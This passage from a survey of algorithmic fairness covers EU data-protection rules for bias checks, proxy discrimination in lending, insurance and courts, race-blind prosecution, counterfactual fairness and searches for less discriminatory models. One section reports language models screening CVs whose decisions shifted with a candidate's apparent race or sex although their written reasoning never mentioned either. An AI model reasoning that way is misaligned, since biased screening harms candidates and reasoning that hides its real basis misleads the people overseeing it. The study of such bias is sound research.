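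Deciding which jobseekers to help is a value judgment, even when predictions of their prospects are accurate, because similar predictions can support different policies. Austria's employment service gave less help both to people it predicted had more than a 66% chance of finding short-term work and to those it predicted had less than a 25% chance of finding longer work within two years. It called the system neutral. Sweden uses statistical profiling to give extra support to the people with the worst prospects.

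The argument is strongest where there is evidence of a particular error, and gives much less support to equal selection rates. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from data alone how much of a gap comes from mismeasurement and how much from real inequality, so a correction that closes the whole gap may become positive action. The point about decision rules also proves less than the other two, because a rule that favours women is still a preference even if the previous rule was not neutral.

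They also do not defend every use of a protected attribute that improves accuracy. They think a model could perhaps use a feature for one group and ignore it for another, as Hellman proposes. But adding points to everyone of one sex would almost certainly be unlawful without a causal connection between sex and the outcome, even if it made the scores more accurate. They want the law to impose a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which would give companies a clearer reason to look for bias.

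### Data protection and Article 4a

A company checking for bias needs to know which group people belong to. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Sex and age are not on the list. A lender can therefore compare its approval rates for men and women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent, to do the same for ethnic groups.

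Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed limited use of sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. It applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems, the organisations that develop them or put them on the market under their own name. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced this provision with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The new article extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that bias can also arise from how deployers act and in systems outside the high-risk category, such as some tools that assess permit applications.

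Under Article 4a, an organisation may process special categories of data only "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For everyone except providers of high-risk systems, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets six conditions, which apply on top of the GDPR:

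- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
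- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition seems to rule out giving the data to an independent outside auditor. Article 4a also does not require the newly included organisations to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to examine their data for it.

Article 4a lifts a restriction in data protection law on processing the data, but it leaves the ban on direct discrimination in place and so does not permit decisions by group. A bank could use ethnicity to discover that its model underestimates some applicants, then repair the training data or choose better features. If it instead set a separate cutoff for each ethnic group, it would need to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete the data. It would also need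 a defence under equality law. A bank can record applicants' sex without relying on Article 4a, but it still cannot use sex to set different cutoffs.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but that permission does not cover decisions about a particular person.

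## Whether removing the attribute removes its influence

The law in the United States and Europe gives great weight to whether a decision rule takes the protected attribute as an input. But a model can depend on an attribute it never receives, because the remaining features often reveal it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding. For example, years of online activity may reveal someone's sexual orientation, even if the company using the records for advertising has never noticed the pattern. Hardt and colleagues therefore describe "fairness through unawareness", the policy of leaving the attribute out, as ineffective.

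Redundant encoding distorts predictions only when the attribute helps to predict the outcome and the model is not given it. A feature that is more common in one group then gets a different weight, because it stands in for the group as well as carrying its own information. This change in weight is a proxy effect. If men and women with the same features repay equally often, inferring who is a woman does not improve the predictions, so this effect does not arise. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz expect proxy discrimination to become a bigger challenge as AI improves and datasets grow.

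### Renting as a stand-in for group

Suppose a lender's applicants come in equal numbers from two groups, A and B. In B, 80% of them rent their homes, compared with 20% in A. Everyone starts with a 10% risk of default, renting adds 20 percentage points and belonging to B adds 10:

risk = 0.10 + 0.20 × (rents) + 0.10 × (in B)

If the lender deletes the group column, its model can only compare renters with everyone else. Four in five renters belong to B, so their average risk is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.38. Only one in five of the others belongs to B, so their average risk is 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. The model therefore estimates the effect of renting as 0.26 instead of 0.20. The extra 0.06 is the proxy effect, which equals the effect of belonging to B (0.10) times the difference in B's share between renters and others (0.6).

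More data of the same kind would not correct this. Without the group column, the lender's records look the same as they would if group made no difference and renting itself added 26 points. To tell the two cases apart, the lender has to know which group its past borrowers belonged to.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose that the lender first fit the model with the attribute included, so that renting gets its own weight of 0.20. When scoring applicants, the lender then ignores each applicant's group and gives everyone the average group effect. Half the applicants belong to B, so this average is 0.05, and the estimates are 0.35 for renters and 0.15 for others.

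| Applicants | Share of all | True risk | Group deleted | Group averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, does not rent | 40% | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| A, rents | 10% | 30% | 38% | 35% |
| B, does not rent | 10% | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| B, rents | 40% | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| Average for A | | 14% | 17.2% | 19% |
| Average for B | | 36% | 32.8% | 31% |

A lender worried about proxies could instead delete both the group and renting columns and give everyone the same estimate, 25%. The typical error (the root mean square) would then be about 14 points, compared with 5 for averaging and 4 for deleting the group column alone. Pope and Sydnor tested their method on data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers. They report that it can eliminate proxy effects and keep more accuracy than banning the contentious features would.

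The table also shows why averaging does not satisfy everyone. Averaging suits a defender of treatment parity who wants group to have no effect on the weight of other features. For someone who wants accurate estimates, it is worse than the blind model, which already underestimates the risk in B, because averaging lowers that estimate further. The same would probably happen to Black borrowers at the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited. Averaging also fails to satisfy a supporter of impact parity, because it leaves a gap of 12 points between the groups' average estimates, since more people in B rent.

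Proxy effects can also favour the disadvantaged group. If belonging to B lowered the risk by 10 points, the blind model would estimate the effect of renting at 0.14. Averaging would restore it to 0.20 and widen the gap between the groups' estimates from 8.4 to 12 points.

### The same method in court and in insurance

In criminal justice, the proxy effects seem to work against Black defendants. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) found that all commonly used risk tools leave out race, and many also leave out features such as employment and education. Removing every input correlated with race is impractical, because nearly all of them are. The paper proposes two alternatives. Its "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm averages race out in the way described above, and its "minorities-as-whites" algorithm learns its weights from white defendants and applies them to everyone.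 If A were the white group in the example, the second method would give renters 30% and others 10%. Both estimates are 5 points lower than under averaging, so the difference is still 20 points.

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on data from New York City's pretrial system. Each substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used tools, so the proxy effects in those tools must have been large. But the fall in detentions does not prove that the tools had overestimated Black defendants' risk, since averaging lowers their estimated risk even when it was already too low.

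Small proxy effects matter more to insurers than to courts, because any change in an estimate can change a premium. Lindholm and colleagues proposed an insurance version in 2022, and *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits them with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) restates the three prices that their method compares. Let μ(*x*, *z*) be the expected cost of insuring someone with features *x* in group *z*.

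- The best-estimate price is μ(*x*, *z*), which uses the customer's own group.
- The unawareness price is Σ μ(*x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*), summed over the groups.
- The discrimination-free price is Σ μ(*x*, *z*) P\*(*z*).

The unawareness price weights each group by how likely a person with features *x* is to belong to it. In effect, the insurer guesses the customer's sex from her other details and charges her accordingly. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights, P\*, for everyone, usually each group's share of all customers, as in the renting example.

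With those weights, the insurer may not collect enough to pay its claims. Suppose belonging to B added 10 points only for renters. The average risk would be 24%, but the averaged prices would be 35% for renters and 10% for others, or 22.5% overall. The insurer could make up the shortfall by weighting B at 80% instead of 50%, but in this case that would bring back exactly the unawareness prices. It would therefore do better to raise every price in proportion.

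*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the discrimination-free premium as removing both the direct and the indirect causal effects of the attribute. This claim is too strong for the renting example. If belonging to B leads people to rent, the remaining 12-point gap is an indirect effect of group membership, and averaging does not remove it.

### Hiding race from prosecutors

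A lender can average an attribute out of a formula but can't do the same with a person's judgment. Someone who reads a case file infers race from names, addresses and descriptions, so an institution that wants her to ignore race has to hide those clues.

Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, tried this in the district attorney's office of a large American county. In police reports, their software replaced mentions of race, hair and eye colour, locations, and the names of officers and other people with neutral labels, so a prosecutor could still follow who did what. The prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a provisional decision on whether to charge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the full file and made the final decision, with a written explanation if it differed from the provisional one.

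The researchers tested how easily someone could still infer a suspect's race after redaction. Given one case with a Black suspect and one without, a model with all the case details except race identified the case with the Black suspect 92% of the time. With the redacted report, accuracy fell to 75%. A member of the research team who read redacted reports was right 70% of the time, and the alleged offence alone gave 63% accuracy.

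Prosecutors completed more than 400 of these reviews and eventually charged 57% of the suspects, compared with 52% in cases without a redacted review. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with redaction (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). This is weak evidence about masking in general, because the office had shown little sign of treating races differently beforehand. Masking also applied only to the first decision. In 144 of 416 cases the final decision differed from the first, usually because the prosecutor dropped the case after seeing everything.

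California has since made race-blind review compulsory for prosecutors statewide. An earlier draft of the bill would have required offices to remove "all means" of identifying race, but the final law covers only "direct means", which in practice are explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, people's names, and skin colour. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines the program used by at least half of the state's prosecutors' offices, which is built on a large language model and succeeds the 2021 software. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

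The program removes the required information fairly reliably, missing at least one item in 3.3% of the police narratives tested. To test whether removing that information is enough to hide race, Walia and colleagues had a language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 police reports from 36 states. They used the ratings to tell white from non-white arrestees in the same county. For each kind of redaction, they left out the clues it is meant to remove.

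| Information available | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| After the redactions California requires | 70% |
| After also removing locations, hairstyle and eye colour | 63% |
| Only county demographics, alleged offence and basic features of the text | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. The required redactions remove about two-fifths of what the full report adds to the basic information, and the program's additional redactions remove about another quarter. These figures assume perfect redaction, and an experienced prosecutor may notice more or less than a language model.

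Some clues to race have to stay, such as a victim's exact words, which may be in a dialect. Walia and colleagues also warn that prosecutors who cannot see race may assume that everyone belongs to the group they usually deal with, and treat all suspects more harshly. A randomized trial has tested for such side effects. Its registration, by Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), lists changes in charging rates for everyone as one possible harm, and Arnold Ventures' *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?* describes plans for up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently ended, but did not report its results.

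### Editing race out of a language model

An employer that uses a language model to screen CVs can try to hide race in the same way, or can tell the model to ignore it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared such instructions with a third approach, changing the model's internal processing. They gave models real CVs from IT workers, varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They tested each model with four warnings against bias and averaged the results.

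In a simple version of the task, the warnings kept racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models tested. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed diversity-related phrases from the company description. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may behave differently.

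Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared in any of the model's written reasoning.

Their alternative relies on the finding that language models often represent a concept as a direction in their activations, the lists of numbers they compute as they process text. The researchers ran each model on invented scenarios in which they knew the person's race. They subtracted the average activation for one race from the average for the other, which gave a direction **u** after rescaling, and found the midpoint *b* between the two averages along it. Whenever the model then read a real CV, they moved each activation **v** to that midpoint:

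**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**

They did the same for sex, at every layer of the model. In the four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this edit, which rules out most employers that pay to use a commercial model. As in the renting example, removing the influence of race required data labelled by race.

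The edit also worked when the clue to race was a college rather than a name. When candidates were unnamed, models favoured those who listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap, although the researchers had built the edit from other signals of race. They take this as their best evidence that the models were responding to race, but acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region.

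### What would have happened in another group

A Morehouse graduate might not have gone there if he had been white. Averaging race out of a model would leave the effect of his college in place. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a condition that can remove it. A prediction is counterfactually fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to another group, after allowing for everything about her that group membership causes. In symbols, for a person with features *x* in group *z*, and for every other group *z*′ and score *s*,

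P(p̂\_*z*(*U*) = *s* | *x*, *z*) = P(p̂\_*z*′(*U*) = *s* | *x*, *z*).

Here *U* stands for background factors that group membership does not influence, and the subscript on p̂ is the group the analyst assigns the person to. The analyst infers *U* from what is known about the person, changes the person's group, and works out what their features and prediction would then have been.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to base predictions only on things that group membership does not affect. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that leaves out race and charges more for red cars overcharges members of that race. If it includes race in an ordinary linear model, it can discount the part of the preference for red cars that comes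 from race, and its prices become counterfactually fair. But using race breaks treatment parity, because two people of different races then pay different prices to insure the same car.

In the renting example, the condition can give the lower estimate to the person with the higher true risk. Suppose that group membership affects whether people rent, and that a fifth of people would rent whichever group they belonged to, a fifth would rent in neither and three-fifths would rent only if they belonged to B. Averaged over the two groups, the risks for these three types are 35%, 15% and 25%. A renter in A must be of the first type, so her estimate is 35%. A renter in B has a one-in-four chance of being of the first type and is otherwise of the third, so her estimate is 27.5%. Their true risks are 30% for the renter in A and 40% for the renter in B. Both groups' average estimates are now 25%, so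 the gap between the groups has closed.

The lender's records cannot confirm the assumption about the three types. The same records would give the two renters 33% and 27% if whether a person would rent in A were unrelated to whether she would rent in B. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the general point that the definition has no meaning until an analyst chooses which alternative worlds to consider. Kusner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are generally untestable and should be treated as provisional.

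They tried the method on a survey of 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They assumed that all three partly reflect a hidden quantity, knowledge, which is unrelated to race or sex. The typical error was 0.873 for a model that used race and sex, 0.894 for one that left them out and 0.929 for one based only on inferred knowledge. The loss of accuracy is modest, but the method depends heavily on the assumption about knowledge. If worse schools had left some groups knowing less on average, the model would treat that real difference as bias in the scores.

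### Whether there is a separate attribute to remove

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to trying to separate a person's sex from its effects. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. A causal analyst draws one arrow directly from sex to admission and a second path through choice of department. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this kind of diagram, treats the direct arrow as intentional discrimination.

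The diagram assumes that someone could change one arrow without changing anything else, including what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with trying to isolate the effect of being Catholic from the effects of Sunday Mass and the Pope. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if no Catholic had ever gone to Mass or recognised a pope, Catholicism would be a different religion. These practices partly make up Catholicism, so it makes little sense to call them its effects. In their view, sex works the same way, because part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society is that people expect her to prefer some subjects to others.

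They support this with an example about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. But nobody would call for a law against earlobe discrimination, because earlobes make no difference to the rest of people's lives. If earlobes began to determine which careers people were encouraged to follow, rejecting someone for hers would become a much more serious wrong. Sex discrimination is therefore especially wrong partly because of the social patterns that a causal analyst sets aside as indirect effects.

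Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many smaller changes, some of which an experimenter can make, such as changing the name on a CV. Walia and colleagues similarly follow scholars who see race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of signals such as names, speech and neighbourhood, and measure how much of the bundle each kind of redaction removes. In economics, Rose (2022) accepts that race is a social category but still models discrimination, which he defines as acting on someone's perceived social identity.

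These replies work well for masking and for experiments with names, which only test whether a decision-maker reacts to a particular signal. They are less convincing for counterfactual fairness, which may require an analyst to imagine a whole life in another group, with a different school, neighbourhood and treatment by employers, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism is strongest there. The criticism also affects how to interpret the renting example. The figures of 0.20 for renting and 0.10 for group correctly describe the lender's records, but if unequal access to home ownership is part of what it means to belong to B, the lender cannot assume that the 0.20 has nothing to do with group.

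Their argument does not settle whether the lender may use renting. They say that acting on a feature of this kind is not always wrongful, and that deciding when it is requires a moral theory as well as an account of the group. But the argument affects supporters of treatment parity differently, depending on why they value the rule. Supporters who value it because an auditor can check it lose little, since the auditor can still see whether the model has a column for sex. But if they think sex should play no part in the decision, they need a different rule, because a model without that column may still act on much of what sex means.

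## Whether a model may be trained with the attribute and run without it

An auditor who looks only for a sex column will approve a model even if its engineers used sex throughout its development. Training-only use is meant to shrink the gap in outcomes while still passing such an audit. If it works, an employer or lender gets closer to impact parity and keeps treatment parity, and so seems to avoid choosing between them.

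The earliest method of this kind used the attribute to prune the rules of an expert system. Later methods alter the training data or add a penalty or constraint to the learning algorithm.

### Limiting the link between sex and the score

Zafar and colleagues published one of the best-known methods in 2017. In its simplest form, the model gives each applicant a score *s*(*x*), a weighted sum of her features, and approves her if the score is above zero. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, and an applicant's score shows how far she is from it and on which side.

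Ideally the engineers would limit the gap in approval rates directly. But approval rates change only when someone crosses the boundary, so a small change in the weights often leaves the gap where it was, and an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps gets no guidance. Zafar and colleagues instead limit the covariance between sex and the score, which changes smoothly:

−*c* ≤ (1/*n*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*) *s*(*x*ᵢ) ≤ *c*

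Here *z* is 1 for men and 0 for women, and *z̄* is the share of men. With equal numbers of men and women, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average scores. A lender would use the method as follows:

1. Collect past cases with their features, outcomes and the borrower's sex.
2. Fit an ordinary model to the features and measure the covariance.
3. Choose a smaller value for *c* and find the weights that predict best within that limit.
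4. Compare approval rates on cases held back from training, and lower *c* if the gap is still too large.
5. Put the weights into service. Sex appeared only in the limit, so the model never needs it.

Using the attribute only during training helps legally, because *Ricci* left employers free to consider, before an exam, how to design one that gives everyone a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues criticise training-only methods but accept that these methods fit this part of the ruling well.

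### Hiring by hair length

A model that does not use sex as an input can narrow the gap between men and women only through features that differ between them. Lipton and colleagues show what can result by simulating 2,000 job candidates. The men have 11 years of work experience on average and the women 5. The employer has always hired on experience alone, so a candidate with 12 years has a 99% chance of a job and one with 9 years has a 5% chance. The data also include hair length, which is greater among women but has never affected hiring.

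The researchers used Zafar's method to train a model on 70% of the candidates and tested it on the rest. It brought the women's hiring rate to 105% of the men's by rewarding long hair. As a result, several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and several long-haired men got jobs for which they had too little experience.

The averages explain this. On the simulation's scale, hair length averages about 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men. To give both sexes the same average score, this 9.7-unit difference has to offset women's six fewer years of average experience, so each unit of hair must count as much as 0.62 years. A woman with 12 years of experience and 3 units of hair then scores 13.9, lower than a man with 6 years and 14 units, who scores 14.7.

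Few employers would knowingly give a model data on hair length, but any feature that differs between the sexes can also serve as a proxy for sex. Methods that use sex only in training give engineers a reason to add features that predict sex and nothing else, because these features help the algorithm close the gap between the sexes.

### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

An employer that set a lower experience cutoff for women would hire the most experienced people of each sex. More generally, Lipton and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that a rule with group-specific thresholds that matches a training-only model's selection rate in each group is at least as accurate as that model, and strictly more accurate unless the two make the same decisions.

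The proof compares the people on whom the rules disagree. Let *p* be a person's chance of success given everything known about her, including her group. Both rules select the same share of each group, so for everyone whom only the thresholds select, there is someone in the same group whom only the training-only model selects. The thresholds take the people with the highest *p* in each group, so the first person's *p* is at least as high as the second's. The thresholds' advantage, in successful selections per applicant, is therefore

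(E[*p* | only thresholds select] − E[*p* | only training-only model selects]) × P(only thresholds select) ≥ 0.

Suppose the thresholds select 100 people whom the training-only model rejects, and these people have an average 70% chance of success. The training-only model instead selects 100 others, whose average chance is 40%. It then makes 60 more mistakes on average, because it selects 30 more people who would fail and turns away 30 more who would succeed.

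Group-specific thresholds also preserve the ranking within each group, and the employer can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. They don't change the model's estimates, whereas a constraint during training distorts them, so a score no longer has a clear meaning as a probability.

The theorem assumes that the employer knows every *p* exactly, which is impossible with small or unrepresentative datasets. It also compares training-only use with separate cutoffs, which US law mostly forbids employers and lenders to use. For a firm that cannot use separate cutoffs, the theorem shows what it loses by obeying the law, but it is more useful to compare training-only use with an ordinary attribute-blind model.

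### Tests on real data

Lipton and colleagues made both comparisons using about 9,000 applications to a master's programme at a large US university. Reviewers had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to create a bias to correct. The applicants' other details, such as country and academic interests, gave only weak clues to sex. Given one man and one woman, a model could tell from these details which was which 59% of the time.

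On the half of the applications reserved for testing, an ordinary model selected women at 71.4% of the men's rate. Zafar's method raised the ratio to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. It switched 43 applicants from admission to refusal, including 5 women whose files looked more like men's. Many of those who gained admission were men whose files looked more like women's. Group-specific thresholds raised the ratio to 78.3% at the same accuracy as Zafar's method, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

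Five women out of thousands of applicants is not many, and at equal accuracy the thresholds were barely better. It matters more that, with such weak clues to sex, the training-only method could close less than a quarter of the gap.

The researchers then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The table gives the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, with thresholds chosen to match the accuracy of the model that uses the attribute only in training.

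| Prediction | Protected attribute | Ordinary model | Training-only | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

For a firm that cannot use thresholds, these results are mixed. The training-only method greatly narrowed the gap in the customer departure data and lost only one percentage point of accuracy. It did nothing useful in the income data, and in the credit data it widened the gap while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues attribute that failure to approximations in this method. They let the thresholds lose just as much accuracy, so the 100% in the credit row is less impressive than it looks.

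### Networks that learn to identify the group

Zafar's method did poorly on the admissions data because the files contained little information about sex, but richer data create the opposite problem. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained neural networks on photographs of celebrities to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive". They wanted each network to make positive predictions at equal rates for groups defined by a second label, such as sex, which it did not receive as an input. During training, they added a penalty equal to λ times the squared difference between the groups' average predictions.

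They then tried to recover the second label from the network's last layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer, for 72 pairs of labels and 12 values of λ per pair. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stricter penalty tended to make the second label easier to recover, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In the networks that predicted attractiveness, the accuracy of recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%, because the networks had learned to tell the groups apart in order to equalise their results.

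To find out whether the networks used this information, the researchers built one that did so openly. It computes a score *f*(*x*) for attractiveness and an estimate *g*(*x*) of the person's sex, and decides on the basis of

*F*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *a*₁*g*(*x*) + *a*₂,

which amounts to a different cutoff for each inferred sex. With suitable values of *a*₁ and *a*₂, it matched the decisions of a penalised network about as closely as a retrained copy of that network did. When the researchers switched the inferred sex, up to 30% of the decisions changed. Retraining from a different random start changed only about 7%.

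Lohaus and colleagues conclude that such networks treat people differently by sex, and that using them would probably be unlawful in many American settings. For jobs, they cite the 1991 ban on different cutoff scores for different groups. They acknowledge that their results show only that some methods do this on some data. Where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly, few decisions depended on inferred sex. They also do not expect the same result from methods that try to remove all information about group membership from a network's internal representation. The result may not extend to lending either, because a face reveals sex much more reliably than a loan application does.

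These findings and the hair-length example show a problem with applying a penalty only during training. When the data reveal the group clearly, the model can apply separate cutoffs without a sex column. When they reveal it only partly, the model rewards people for resembling the favoured group. Neither result is what most people who want decisions to ignore sex intend.

### Choosing among equally good models

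Defenders of training-only use reply that a firm can narrow the gap without such a penalty. It can train many models in the ordinary way, compare their results by group, and adopt one with a small gap. Training involves random choices, such as which past cases to sample, so the same procedure can produce many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about particular people. This is called model multiplicity. If the models' gaps also differ, the firm can choose a less discriminatory algorithm with little loss of accuracy.

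*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) defines a less discriminatory algorithm as a model that can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. The definition requires projections because anyone who already has the data can construct a model that appears to meet both criteria. For instance, a rule could approve exactly those past borrowers who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. This rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no gap on the new ones, but it would be useless for judging the next applicant. A court therefore has to ask how an alternative would perform on new people, and should be more doubtful if the alternative is much more complex than the original.

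Two models may look identical before launch, and later applications may show that the one the lender rejected has the smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues think a court should judge the lender's past conduct on what the lender could have known at the time. But a court that wants to prevent future harm has good reason to use the newer data, and their paper does not resolve that tension.

A firm might object that a smaller gap always costs accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that this holds only for models that are already very accurate. They measure a model's utility *U* as the share of good applicants it approves minus λ times the share of bad applicants it approves. A rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever *U* is no higher than

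*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the groups' base rates, with *b*₁ the higher.

In the lending example at the start, 60 more men than women would repay. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could equalise approval rates by changing 60 of its 2,000 decisions, and would still be 97% accurate. So for any model less accurate than that, some rule is at least as accurate and has no gap in approval rates. But no lender knows exactly who will repay, and the one in the example could not equalise approval rates without either using sex or ignoring credit history. Laufer and colleagues caution that the alternatives in their proof may not be available or easy to find.

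They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A firm with full information can still get as close to that model as it likes. For linear models, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) search for the least discriminatory one with mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation, while limiting both false positives and false negatives.

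Simple retraining produces modest gains. On the census income data, Laufer and colleagues trained 100 versions of a model in each search and picked the one with the smallest gap on a separate set of people. On new people, its gap was smaller than the average version's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and about 1 for random forests. Utility fell significantly for logistic regression but rose slightly for random forests. On a smaller German credit dataset, the search did not reliably narrow the gap. Even with random forests on the income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on new people only 37% of the time. An honest search will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and the researchers warn against punishing firms for this.

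### When a firm may stop searching

Retraining can go on indefinitely, and lenders have complained that nobody has told them how much is enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that a firm should train another model only if the expected reduction in the gap is worth the cost. If the smallest gap after *t* models is *u*, then with confidence 1 − δ one more model will reduce it on average by no more than

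*u* × [1 − ((*t* − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(*t* − 1))].

The part in square brackets is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best so far, and *u* is the most it could gain. With a gap of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the limit on the expected gain is 0.74 points after 100 models and 0.10 points after 1,000. The firm can show this calculation to a court. If the firm stops earlier, the calculation gives a rough idea of how little the firm values a smaller gap.

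The formula is conservative because it allows for the possibility that the next model has no gap. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gain from each additional model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. Gaps often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5 points. Training about 4 million models would have cost roughly $165 in rented computing time.

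These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Each model was trained on samples of at most 3,000 records, whereas lenders often have hundreds of thousands or millions. With more data, each model would cost more and the models would probably be more alike, so there would be less to gain from choosing among them. The guarantee also covers only repetitions of the same training procedure. A firm that has stopped retraining might still find a much better model by collecting different data or trying new features.

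### How lenders have searched

American lenders have long looked for such alternatives, but seldom in this way. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams first check a model's features for obvious proxies, and some teams sort the features into green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, they also compare results by race and sex, usually guessing race from surname and address.

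If the gap is too large, most lenders remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. Several interviewees said this no longer works for complex models. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. One engineer had used adversarial training, which changes the model itself, and found it far more effective than removing features.

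Most lenders avoid methods like that because they fear that any use of race in training counts as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, but because of it many lenders do not let the people who build a model see demographic data, or even the results of the bias tests. One engineer described colleagues who were told that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the demographic data. Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks, which can learn to identify a group from repeated feedback about it.

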